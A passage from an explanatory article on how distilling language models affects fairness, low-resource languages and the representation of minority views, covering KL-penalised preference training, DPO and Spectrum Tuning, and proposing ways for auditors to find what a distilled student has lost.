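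Lukasik and colleagues also tested how distillation affects different groups of people, using models that predict from census-type records whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. This is direct evidence of harm to small groups, but the models were random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have little in common with language models.

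### When distillation made models fairer

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found the opposite effect on people. They varied the temperature used in training, as Hinton and colleagues had, not the temperature at which a teacher generates text.

They measured fairness by the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in how often a model correctly predicts yes and the other in how often it wrongly predicts yes. One task was to recognise smiles in photographs of younger and older celebrities. Another was to detect toxic posts, where they compared posts that mentioned gender or race with posts that didn't. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

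| Task and groups | Teacher | Student without distillation | Distilled, temperature 1 | Temperature 5 | Temperature 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, by age | 4.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Toxic posts, by mention of gender | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Toxic posts, by mention of race | 1.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

At a temperature of 1, distillation barely helped. Higher temperatures shrank the gaps with little change in accuracy, but the trend did not hold at 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities become almost equal and contain little information. A gap can shrink because the better-served group does worse, and this measure doesn't distinguish that from an improvement for the other group. The toxicity test uses posts about a group, so it provides little evidence of how well the student understands posts by the group's members.

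The teacher's gap was smaller than the undistilled student's in all three rows, so a student that copied its teacher more closely should become fairer. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's ImageNet results support this explanation. As the temperature rose from 2 to 10, the number of classes on which a student differed significantly from its teacher fell from 314 to 86, while the number on which it differed from an undistilled student rose from 77 to 408. Higher temperatures seem to pass on both the teacher's strengths and its weaknesses, which would help where the teacher treats groups evenly and hurt where it is confidently wrong, as with Lukasik and colleagues' worst classes.

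These experiments involve one round of distillation. Over repeated rounds of training on generated text, Proskurina and colleagues saw gender gaps grow.

### Small models and small languages

Language models differ in quality across languages before anyone distils them. Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, measured how far small models diverge from large ones in 13 languages. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and a large verifier accepts or rejects them, which speeds up writing if the two usually agree. With $t_j$ for the verifier's probabilities and $s_j$ for the draft model's, the chance of acceptance is

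$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |t_j - s_j|$$

If the verifier answers the street question 70/20/10 and the draft model 91/7/2, the sum is 0.42 and the verifier accepts 79% of proposals.

Paudel and colleagues used two pairs of models, Qwen 3.5 (9 and 0.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 1 billion). The models generally diverged more in languages with less text on the web. Acceptance rates also tended to be lower in those languages, a pattern that was strong for translation from English and weaker for stories. But the amount of text doesn't fully explain the differences. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports a 13% gap in acceptance between the best and worst languages on school mathematics. The worst was Japanese, which has plenty of text online.

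Paudel and colleagues then distilled each large model into its small partner, separately for each language. In one version, the large model translated English sentences and the small one learned the large model's 20 most likely tokens at each position. The table shows the Qwen pair's translation quality in chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation's short character sequences overlap with those of a human translation. The last column is calculated from the other three scores.

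| Language | Text in a large web collection | Large model | Small model | Small model, distilled | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 8.7 MB | 22.0 | 13.1 | 22.0 | 100% |
| Guarani | 42 MB | 12.6 | 9.4 | 12.4 | 94% |
| Occitan | 200 MB | 37.3 | 17.7 | 32.9 | 78% |
| Yoruba | 310 MB | 18.3 | 8.7 | 16.6 | 82% |
| Hawaiian | 350 MB | 28.9 | 9.8 | 26.8 | 89% |
| Igbo | 400 MB | 21.1 | 10.5 | 18.1 | 72% |
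| Amharic | 2.7 GB | 13.3 | 0.9 | 11.3 | 84% |
| Nepali | 27 GB | 41.3 | 5.0 | 35.4 | 84% |
| Hindi | 130 GB | 28.7 | 16.8 | 26.7 | 83% |
| Spanish | 1.4 TB | 58.7 | 44.4 | 51.5 | 50% |
| German | 1.7 TB | 49.9 | 37.8 | 42.7 | 40% |
| Chinese | 2.7 TB | 31.4 | 19.9 | 25.6 | 50% |

Before distillation, the small model reached about three-quarters of the large model's score in Spanish and German, but only 12% in Nepali and 7% in Amharic. Distillation closed most of the gap in the smaller languages, a larger share than in Spanish, German or Chinese. The Nepali score rose from 5.0 to 35.4 after training on about 3,000 sentences. Such a large jump from so little data suggests that the small model already had some knowledge of Nepali and mainly had to learn to use it.

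With the Llama pair, distillation didn't favour small languages in this way. It closed 66–77% of the gap in Hindi, Spanish, German and Chinese, but only 24% in Yoruba and 35% in Igbo. The Hawaiian test had just 25 sentences, so its scores are very uncertain. A student that catches up with a weak teacher may still not help speakers much. In Tamazight, the thirteenth language, both Qwen models scored 1.5 after distillation, and Paudel and colleagues describe much of the output in their tests as unusable.

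The gains also depended on the task. Training on translations raised acceptance rates for translation in every language but often lowered them for stories. Paudel and colleagues also tried distilling on general text, training the small model to match the large one's probabilities for existing documents. Both tasks improved in some languages, and both got worse in others. They point out that text collections for small languages often cover few genres, such as Bible translations or children's stories.

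### An unchanged average in ten languages

A hidden loss much like the one in the opening calculation also appears in mathematics. In *Knowing When to Teach*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 500 problems in each of ten languages, using on-policy self-distillation, in which only the teacher sees a worked solution. The 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 22.37% both before and after training.

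| Languages | Before | Ordinary self-distillation | Cho and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, Telugu, Swahili | 7.6% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Japanese, Korean, Thai | 24.1% | 21.6% | 27.6% |
| English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese | 32.2% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| All ten | 22.4% | 22.4% | 25.1% |

In Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, the drop is from 85 correct answers to 73 in 1,125 attempts, which could be due to chance. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters improved slightly in these languages after the same training, so a loss isn't inevitable.

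Cho and colleagues found a plausible cause in the teacher's predictions, which can start to match the student's mistakes. In a Korean example, the student wrote that a dodecagon has ten sides. The first two times, the teacher predicted twelve instead. When the student repeated the mistake later, the teacher also predicted ten, even though the solution was in its input. The teacher tended to start following the student earlier in languages with less training data.

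Their method stops the teacher's guidance at about the point where the teacher's predictions begin to match the student's. It also discards the attempt unless the teacher can still reach the right answer from that point. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the method gave the best average accuracy in all three groups of languages.

### Teacher, data, student and temperature

How well a student performs in a language depends heavily on how well its teacher handles that language. *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared general multilingual teachers with versions first adapted to Maltese, Slovak or Swahili, and the adapted teachers produced the best students in every case. These models were encoders, which analyse text instead of writing it.

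Good transfer data, the text or images on which the student learns from the teacher, can make up for a weak teacher. *Distilling Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes students that outperformed their image-and-text teacher. The teacher was poor at Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, but the students' training data included all three. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the teacher to generate several translations of each sentence into and out of small languages. Random sampling gave the training text a richer vocabulary than beam search did, but slightly lowered translation quality.

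More data doesn't guarantee a benefit from the teacher, though. In *When Does Knowledge Distillation Hurt?*, Sumit, Srizon and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to summarise Bangla news, using a collection of 141,000 articles. Ordinary distillation raised its score for overlap with human summaries only from 0.2365 to 0.2368. They estimated that the teacher's signal pushed the student in an unhelpful direction on 51% of the examples they checked. Giving the teacher more weight where it was confident, and adding a second teacher, raised the score to 0.2587. The same method improved on training without a teacher in ten of 15 other languages, but the average gain wasn't statistically significant.

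A larger student usually starts closer to its teacher. When Paudel and colleagues replaced the smallest Qwen draft model with versions of 2 and 4 billion parameters, acceptance rates for translation rose in every language. A student's design can matter as well. In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-4B into students that replaced three-quarters of its attention layers, which look back at all earlier tokens, with layers that keep a running summary and need less computation. Moving the remaining attention layers three places earlier, so that the first layer was an attention layer, lowered perplexity by about 1% in the median language but by 3–13% in Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Burmese and Khmer. None of the students had finished learning, so the better design may only have helped them learn faster.

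The evidence on training temperature comes from classifiers and may not apply to models that write text. If it does, raising the temperature should help a small language only when the teacher is good at that language. If the teacher's Telugu is poor, a student that copies it more faithfully will probably have poor Telugu too.

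## What does this mean for aligning models with people who disagree?

How much a student model's narrower range matters depends on what people want from the model. A polling firm that simulates a town's residents needs a model that gives each answer about as often as the residents would. A resident who wants to understand the dispute over the main street needs one reply that covers the major arguments, and someone campaigning to close the street on weekends needs a model that can argue for the closures well.

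### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines a separate kind of pluralism for each of these needs. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It has Overton pluralism if it gives every reasonable answer, usually combined in one reply. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully adopts a particular perspective when a user asks it to.

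Suppose a town's residents split 70/20/10 on the street question, as the teacher does. Each student below then fails one test and passes the other two.

| | One-letter answers | Asked to explain the debate | Asked to argue for weekends only | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 91/7/2 | Covers all three views | Argues it well | Distributional |
| Second student | 70/20/10 | Argues for one view | Argues it well | Overton |
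| Third student | 70/20/10 | Covers all three views | Argues for full closure | Steerable |

The first student is the sharpened one. If the teacher matches the population, any sharpening reduces distributional pluralism.

Sharpening can increase Overton pluralism, making a model more even-handed within each reply, if the teacher's most common reply is a balanced overview. Suppose the teacher gives an overview in 60% of its replies and splits the rest 70/20/10 among three one-sided answers. Halving the temperature raises the share of overviews to 81%. If only 20% of the teacher's replies are overviews, the same change cuts their share to 10%.

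Steerable pluralism can survive sharpening if the user's instruction is explicit, but weak hints may stop working. Suppose a user mentions running a market stall on Saturdays, which makes the answer "weekends only" 20 times as likely relative to the other answers. The teacher then gives that answer 69% of the time, but the sharpened student gives it less than 30% of the time.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of one person's answers, or of draws from an unfamiliar distribution, and asked them to predict the next one. In 76 comparisons, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their pre-trained versions 35 times and more accurate seven times. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that instruction tuning creates strong expectations that examples can't easily override. The experiment didn't isolate the effect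 of distillation, but a student distilled from an instruction-tuned model may well have the same weakness.

### Several views in one reply

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that alignment mostly replaces one kind of pluralism with another. They compared the seven-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests, sampling five replies to each question.

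The chat model's replies to the same controversial question shared more of their words than the base model's did (0.36 against 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1), but they were also eleven times as long. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model far more often presented both sides.

Lake and colleagues also looked for useful content that alignment had removed. They had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base-model reply was, and how much of its content also appeared in the chat model's reply. Base-model replies with content missing from the chat model's reply were usually unhelpful, and some were not answers at all. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of variety comes from dropping poor replies and combining good ones.

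If Lake and colleagues are right, distillation may threaten minority views less than the earlier calculations suggest. When every teacher reply covers A, B and C, a single sample per prompt exposes the student to all three, and lowering the temperature doesn't remove any of them. The student still has to learn to write such replies, and Lake and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

Their evidence has several gaps, though. If the base model expresses a view in one reply out of ten, five samples have a 59% chance of missing it. The "both" label covers only two sides, so a reply with arguments for and against full closure would count as "both" even if it never mentioned weekends. GPT-4 is an aligned model, so it may rate views as unhelpful because they are unusual among such models. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they tested small models on English questions, didn't study opinions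 related to identity, and couldn't detect views that the base model lacked.

It is also unclear how reliably alignment produces balanced replies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument that current alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long conversational replies tend to include several perspectives. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that people often prefer assertive answers, and that training on those preferences could push models back towards giving only one side.

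### Align first or distil first?

Developers often distil a small model and then train it on human preferences, because preference training takes less compute on a small model. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that developers should do the preference training before distilling.

Preference training usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model before this training. If distillation has almost removed a desirable behaviour from that reference, Cha and Cho expect two problems. The student rarely produces the behaviour, so training has few chances to reward it (the sampling trap), and the penalty discourages the student from producing it more often (the learning trap).

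They first tested this on a toy dataset like the one in their earlier study. A broad model had six Gaussians to cover the eight clusters, a student distilled from it had three or four, and the reward was highest at the centre of one cluster. Before preference training, the broad model already produced more than twice as many samples near the maximum reward as the three-Gaussian student. Aligning the broad model before distilling it gave higher rewards than the usual reverse order in nearly every setting, with all three training algorithms. It also usually gave more consistent results across 20 runs.

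Cha and Cho then used the same three sizes of SmolLM2 model as in that study, and distilled the 360-million-parameter model into the 135-million-parameter student at a temperature of 0.95. They either aligned the 360-million-parameter model and then distilled it, or aligned the student directly. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, aligning first produced a model that had a higher reward, matched the target better and covered more of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's text. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), aligning first again led to a higher reward and a better match, but slightly less coverage.

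These results don't show that aligning before distillation preserves rare behaviour. The reward came from another small model, distilled at a temperature of 0.8, and was generally higher for text to which that model assigned high probability, so the experiment mostly rewarded common text. The align-first route also did its preference training on a model with more than twice as many parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of order from the effect of size. Distillation at a temperature of 0.95 was also mild. In Cha and Cho's earlier study, it lowered the probability the student gave to typical reference text by only about 4% compared with distillation at 1.0. A fairer test would also align an undistilled model with 135 million parameters.

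*RL Starts before RL* (2026) complicates the choice of order because it found that on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning can help. Distillation with forward KL gave a better starting point than the alternative tested, even though the two students initially solved similar shares of problems. These tasks had correct answers, so the result may not extend to opinions. The study also found that checking only a student's top answers can miss differences from the teacher. On text tasks, a fine-tuned model agreed with the teacher's most likely token slightly more often than the distilled one did (94.25% against 93.82%), but its probabilities for the most likely tokens as a group were further from the teacher's.

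Aligning first and distilling last doesn't guarantee that alignment survives either. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared ordinary assistants with models distilled from a reasoning teacher. The distilled models leaked less private information in several tests, but on harmless prompts they gave stereotyped responses 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the assistants. Some of the stereotyping may have come from the teacher, but a developer who aligns first still needs to test the distilled model.

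### How hard is it to bring back a rare view?

The mathematics of the KL penalty shows how far Cha and Cho's argument goes. Let $p$ be the model's probability for an answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At the maximum, $r - \beta\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability between answers would improve the total. This produces the formula used earlier to compare reinforcement learning with self-distillation:

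$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A view with a reference share of $q$ therefore reaches 50% if its reward exceeds that of all the other answers by $\beta\log\frac{1-q}{q}$.

| Share in the reference model | Reward advantage needed to reach 50% | With β = 0.1 | With β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2β | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 3.9β | 0.39 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 6.9β | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8β | 1.4 | 9.7 |

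The required advantage grows with the logarithm of a view's rarity, so making the view a hundred times rarer, from 10% to 0.1%, roughly triples the advantage it needs. In the SmolLM2 experiments, β was 0.7 and rewards could reach about 8.5, so even a behaviour that started at 0.1% could in theory have become the most common one.

Cha and Cho point out that the penalty becomes infinite as the reference probability approaches zero. This is true if the student's probability stays fixed, but the student normally starts as a copy of the reference, so the penalty starts at zero. If an answer's probability then rises from 0.1% to 50%, the penalty on it reaches only $\beta\log 500$, or about 6.2β. Cha and Cho acknowledge that forgotten behaviours rarely have a probability of exactly zero.

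Sampling is a more serious problem, because a high reward can't help a view that the student never expresses during training. In a batch of 64 replies, the size used in the PPO runs, a view that the student expresses 10% of the time is almost certain to appear, while a 0.1% view has a 6% chance. A one-in-a-million view would appear about once in 16,000 batches.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study of planning, found that KL penalties help preserve variety when the base model is already capable, but can hold back learning when the base model gives valid answers low probability. Both effects occur because the penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model.

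### What DPO does with a rare answer

DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, doesn't need a separate reward model. For a preferred reply $w$ and a rejected one $l$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where

$$z = \beta\left(\log\frac{p(w)}{p(l)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. Training pushes up the log-ratio of the two replies with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-z)$. Cha and Cho argue that this push vanishes if the reference gives the preferred reply almost no probability, because $z$ is then large.

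But $z$ is large only when the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's is much higher in the student than in the reference. The two models are identical when training starts, so $z=0$ and $\sigma(-z)=0.5$, however rare the preferred reply is. The push weakens later, as that reply becomes more likely. Suppose these are the only two replies and the preferred one starts at 0.1%. With β = 0.7, the push has fallen to a tenth of its starting strength by the time that reply reaches about 6%. With β = 0.1, two-thirds of the push remains even when the two replies are equally likely. Cha and Cho's argument therefore describes a slowdown at high β, which may be severe if training is short.

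When people disagree, β also determines the model's answer probabilities at the end of training. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "weekends only" to full closure. DPO then multiplies the reference model's ratio of the first answer to the second by $(60/40)^{1/\beta}$. The table gives the final ratio, starting from the teacher's 1 to 7 or the sharpened student's 1 to 49.

| β | Starting from the teacher | Starting from the sharpened student |
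|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 to 3.9 | 1 to 27 |
| 1.0 | 1 to 4.7 | 1 to 33 |

Raters preferred one view to the other by 1.5 to 1. At high β, the view most raters preferred remains much less common than the other, and starting from the sharpened student makes this imbalance seven times worse. At β = 0.1, the teacher overshoots the raters' ratio, while the student happens to land near it.

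### A perfect reward can still shrink a minority view

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that these distortions occur even when the reward model has no errors. Without a KL penalty, a model trained to maximise reward always gives the most popular answer, even if people prefer it by only 51% to 49%. Adding the penalty prevents this, but carries over the reference model's imbalance.

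In the earlier example, a town's residents split 50/30/20 among three answers. If the reward for each answer is the logarithm of its share, the rewards describe the residents' preferences exactly under the choice model that such training normally assumes.

| | A: yes | B: no | C: weekends only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Teacher before preference training | 70% | 20% | 10% |
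| Teacher after preference training, β = 1 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Sharpened student after preference training, β = 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.8% |

"Weekends only" was already too rare in the teacher, and preference training halves its share. The formula multiplies the reference model's shares by the town's shares, so it counts the majority's advantage twice. Aligning before distillation doesn't prevent this.

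Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The optimum is then proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives 50/30/20 whatever the starting model. They adapted the method for text and used it to fine-tune two models. Divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method can match people's preferences only as well as the reward model does, and the dialect and survey studies suggest that reward models may represent some groups poorly.

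Rewarding all views equally doesn't restore a view's lost share either, because it leaves the starting ratios unchanged, as *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also proves. A view that distillation has reduced from 10% to 2% stays at 2%.

A developer can't solve the problem just by choosing β well. If raters score a minority view half a point lower than the majority view, its probability relative to the majority view falls by a factor of two at β = 0.7 and by almost 150 at β = 0.1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* similarly concludes that weak penalties tend to produce concentrated targets, whichever direction of KL is used. But strong penalties can reduce performance on some tasks. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a strong penalty preserved varied solutions on a pantry-planning task without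 reducing success. On a mathematics task, a model trained with the same setting solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that replayed earlier solutions.

The same formula explains when order matters. Suppose distillation does nothing except lower the temperature to 0.8, and "weekends only" starts at 10%. The table shows how its final share depends on its reward relative to the other two answers.

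| Reward for "weekends only" | Align, then distil | Distil, then align |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2β higher | 53% | 40% |
| β higher | 20% | 16% |
| Equal | 7% | 7% |
| β lower | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Aligning a model before distilling it helps the views that the reward favours, because distillation then sharpens a distribution in which they are already more common, but it slightly hurts the views that the reward disfavours. Cha and Cho's advice therefore suits a developer who wants to promote a rare behaviour that raters value, such as admitting uncertainty, but doesn't help a minority whose opinions most raters dislike.

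### Which views should a model keep?

Some of the variety that alignment and distillation remove is worth removing. If 5% of a population believes a false claim about a medicine, few people would want an assistant to repeat it in 5% of its replies. A user also normally sees only one reply, so under perfect distributional pluralism each user would see a randomly chosen opinion. Sorensen and colleagues accept that matching a population can reproduce harmful views and is unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. They recommend it mainly for tasks such as simulating a population or studying a culture.

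Overton pluralism avoids the lottery, but someone has to decide which views belong in the window. Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, warn that a badly drawn window produces false balance by treating a weak position the same as a well-supported one. A window that is too narrow excludes reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. If 10% of a town supports "weekends only", that view would count as reasonable with a threshold of 5% but not with one of 15%. A national poll could also exclude a view that 60% of a small community holds, since a community with 2% of the population would add only 1.2% to the view's national support.

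Steerable pluralism gives users more say in which perspective a model expresses, but developers still decide which perspectives to allow. A model may also answer a request for a group's perspective with a stereotype of the group.

People who favor trimming the tail are right that no system can treat every unusual output as a minority view, since most of the rare tokens at any point in a text are mistakes. But sharpening removes answers because they are rare, without checking whether they are wrong. A developer who lowers the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 makes "weekends only" less common along with the spelling errors, probably without considering the street question. This seems the best reason to separate the two decisions, using tests for errors to remove errors and deciding openly which opinions to keep.

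Training on pooled preferences doesn't automatically serve people well, even on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compared the average satisfaction that alignment methods deliver with the best achievable average. When users have different preferences, standard methods with a KL penalty can fall short by an exponentially large factor in the worst case, or even an unlimited one, depending on how developers choose the pairs that people compare. These worst cases may be rare.

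Developers also have to choose between raising average satisfaction and protecting the users who are worst off. Suppose one style of reply scores 9 out of 10 with nine-tenths of users and 1 with the rest, while another scores 7 with everyone. The first has the higher average, 8.2, but the second is far better for the minority. Sorensen and colleagues propose benchmarks that model each member of a representative jury and combine their ratings with an explicit rule, which can range from taking the average to taking the lowest rating. The rule lets outsiders see which side the developer took, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

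### Restoring the range

Spectrum Tuning is meant to restore all three properties that its creators measured: steerability, coverage of valid answers and agreement with a population. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, personal preferences and random draws. Each training example contains a task description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. The model predicts each output from the description and the earlier outputs, and is scored only on those predictions. Because many outputs fit the same description, the model predicts best when it learns how often each one occurs.

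They applied the method to three pre-trained models and tested them on data from new sources. The table shows the distance between the models' answers and people's on GlobalOpinionQA, where lower is better.

| Model | Pre-trained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

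Most of Spectrum Tuning's gain over instruction-tuned models comes from keeping the range of answers that the pre-trained models already had. Across seven datasets and three models, it matched people better than pre-training did in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. The improvement was larger on 22 tasks with many valid answers. Given only a description of the task, Spectrum-tuned models produced an average of 37 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6 for the pre-trained models and 12 for the instruction-tuned ones. However, Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and they often ignored requirements such as a word limit.

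One of the three models, a Gemma 3, was a distilled student, because Google used distillation in pre-training every Gemma 3 model. The experiment shows that the method works on at least one distilled model. It doesn't show that the method restored anything distillation had removed, because it didn't compare the student with its teacher or with an undistilled model of the same size.

There is good reason to expect Spectrum Tuning to help after distillation, though, because it learns from human answers. A student that has almost stopped saying "weekends only" can relearn that answer from the data without first having to produce it. For a developer who has already distilled a model, this may be more practical than starting again with the tuning first.

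*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for balanced replies instead, training a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier method, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several community-specific models and needed another model to summarise their replies.

Developers can also widen a model's answers without training it. Wu and colleagues averaged answers over invented demographic perspectives, and the distance from real survey answers was 8% to 26% lower than with Modular Pluralism. Weighting every demographic group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, even though the aim was to match the whole population. Errors were larger for the larger groups, which helps explain this. The population weights were also rough, because Wu and colleagues multiplied separate statistics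 for age, religion and other traits as if these were independent.

One of their four models, Qwen3-14B, was a student that Alibaba had distilled in post-training. Its distance from the survey answers fell from 0.41 to 0.28, but again there was no teacher for comparison. A different model, Mistral-7B, wrote the perspectives for all four, so the method may have supplied views that the student would not have suggested. The method still relies on the student to work out how someone with each perspective would answer. If distillation has left the student with only a caricature of a group, adding more perspectives will only add more caricatured answers to the average.

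## How can an auditor find what a student dropped?

A student can match its teacher's benchmark score after losing many of the teacher's rarer answers. To find those losses, an auditor needs a list of answers that might be missing, other models to compare the student with, and often thousands of replies. What the auditor can find also depends heavily on how much access they have to the teacher.

### Equal scores, different answers

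If two models each score 80% on a test, they could both be right on as few as 60% of the questions, with each model alone getting a different 20% right.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found large differences between the predictions of teacher and student image classifiers. They measured agreement, the share of test images for which the teacher and student give the same top answer. On CIFAR-100, their best training recipe reached only about 86% agreement with a teacher made of five networks. Agreement passed 99% on the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits.

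The student's size doesn't explain the gap. In another experiment, the teacher and student had identical designs, so a perfect copy was possible. Yet after 5,000 passes through the training images, the student agreed with the teacher on only 83% of them. Agreement came close to 100% only when the student's starting weights were more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's. Stanton and colleagues concluded that training usually fails to find the closest match the student is capable of. So even a student large enough to hold a minority view may lose it.

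Later studies disagree about how closely accuracy follows agreement. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that self-distilled students gained more from distillation when they agreed more with their teachers, although agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between agreement and accuracy in language models, so an auditor of a language model shouldn't infer one from the other.

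### The Distillation Loss Statement

Wang calls the mistaken inference the retention assumption: if a student keeps the teacher's main score, it must have kept the abilities behind that score. Wang's name for a gap that the main score doesn't measure is an off-metric distillation loss. For an ability $c$, it is

$$\Delta_c = \text{average over prompts } x \text{ in } D_c \text{ of } \; d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\, \phi_c(S,x)\big)$$

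Here $T$ is the teacher, $S$ is the student, $\phi_c$ is something the auditor can observe about each model, and $d_c$ measures the difference. For the street question, $\phi_c$ could be the share of responses that give each of the three answers. The prompts $D_c$ must be ones where the ability matters, because on mostly everyday requests, a student that never outputs "weekends only" would show a loss close to zero.

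Wang cites work by Awal, Rochan and Roy on models of computer code. They tested whether distilled models still behaved like their teachers when programs were rewritten without changing what the programs do. They found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores.

Wang proposes that every distillation paper include a Distillation Loss Statement. The left column below lists its eight items, and the right column gives an invented example for a student model that answers residents' questions.

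| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Answers questions about local plans and history |
| Primary metric | 84% on factual questions (teacher: 86%) |
| Critical abilities beyond that metric | Covering minority views, recalling obscure local events |
| Preservation targets | Answer shares on disputed plans, recall of dates |
| Stress distributions | Questions from a public consultation, facts that few documents mention |
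| Observed or unmeasured losses | "Weekends only" fell from 10% to 2%; dialect not tested |
| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Fewer spelling errors |
| Deployment implication | Unsuitable for estimating public opinion |

Wang sets no limits on acceptable losses, because the same loss can be harmless in one use and serious in another. A narrow, low-risk product might need only a short statement. This flexibility makes the statements practical, but it also lets developers decide which abilities are critical and list awkward ones as unmeasured. A developer could write an honest statement that includes little about minority views, so outside auditors would need to be able to add items.

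Wang also lists 50 papers to show that researchers tend to report retained scores and study losses separately. The list isn't a systematic review, so it can't show how common the omission is.

### Building test items from outside sources

An auditor who draws test items only from the teacher's replies will miss the rare answers that the sample happens to leave out.

An auditor can collect opinions from surveys, public consultations and letters to local newspapers. For facts, the auditor can use documents and count how many mention each fact. Dialect tests need text written by speakers of the dialect, since software imitations can sound unnatural. People who hold a view should check how the test describes it, because otherwise the auditor may test for a distorted version of the view.

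The teacher's replies are still useful because they may contain answers that no survey lists. The auditor can also use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how much the sample missed. If 80 answers each occur exactly once in 1,000 replies to one question, an estimated 8% of the teacher's probability belongs to answers that haven't appeared yet.

If we set aside one of the 1,000 replies at random, there is an 8% chance that none of the other 999 gives the same answer, because 80 of the replies give an answer that occurs only once. The teacher's next reply therefore has roughly an 8% chance of giving an answer that isn't in the sample. With a sample of this size, the estimate is accurate to about two percentage points.

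The estimate doesn't identify the missing answers, which could be minority views or nonsense. The estimate also depends on how the auditor groups the replies. Treating "weekends only" and "Saturdays and Sundays" as different answers would make the unseen share look larger.

### Choosing models to compare

The auditor needs both the teacher and an undistilled model of the student's size, trained on the same text, to separate the effects of distillation from those of size. The table shows how to interpret a test of one fact or view.

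| Teacher has it | Undistilled model has it | Student has it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Distillation lost it |
| Yes | No | No | The student is too small |
| No | Yes | No | The student inherited the teacher's gap |
| No | No | No | The training text lacked it, or the test item is faulty |

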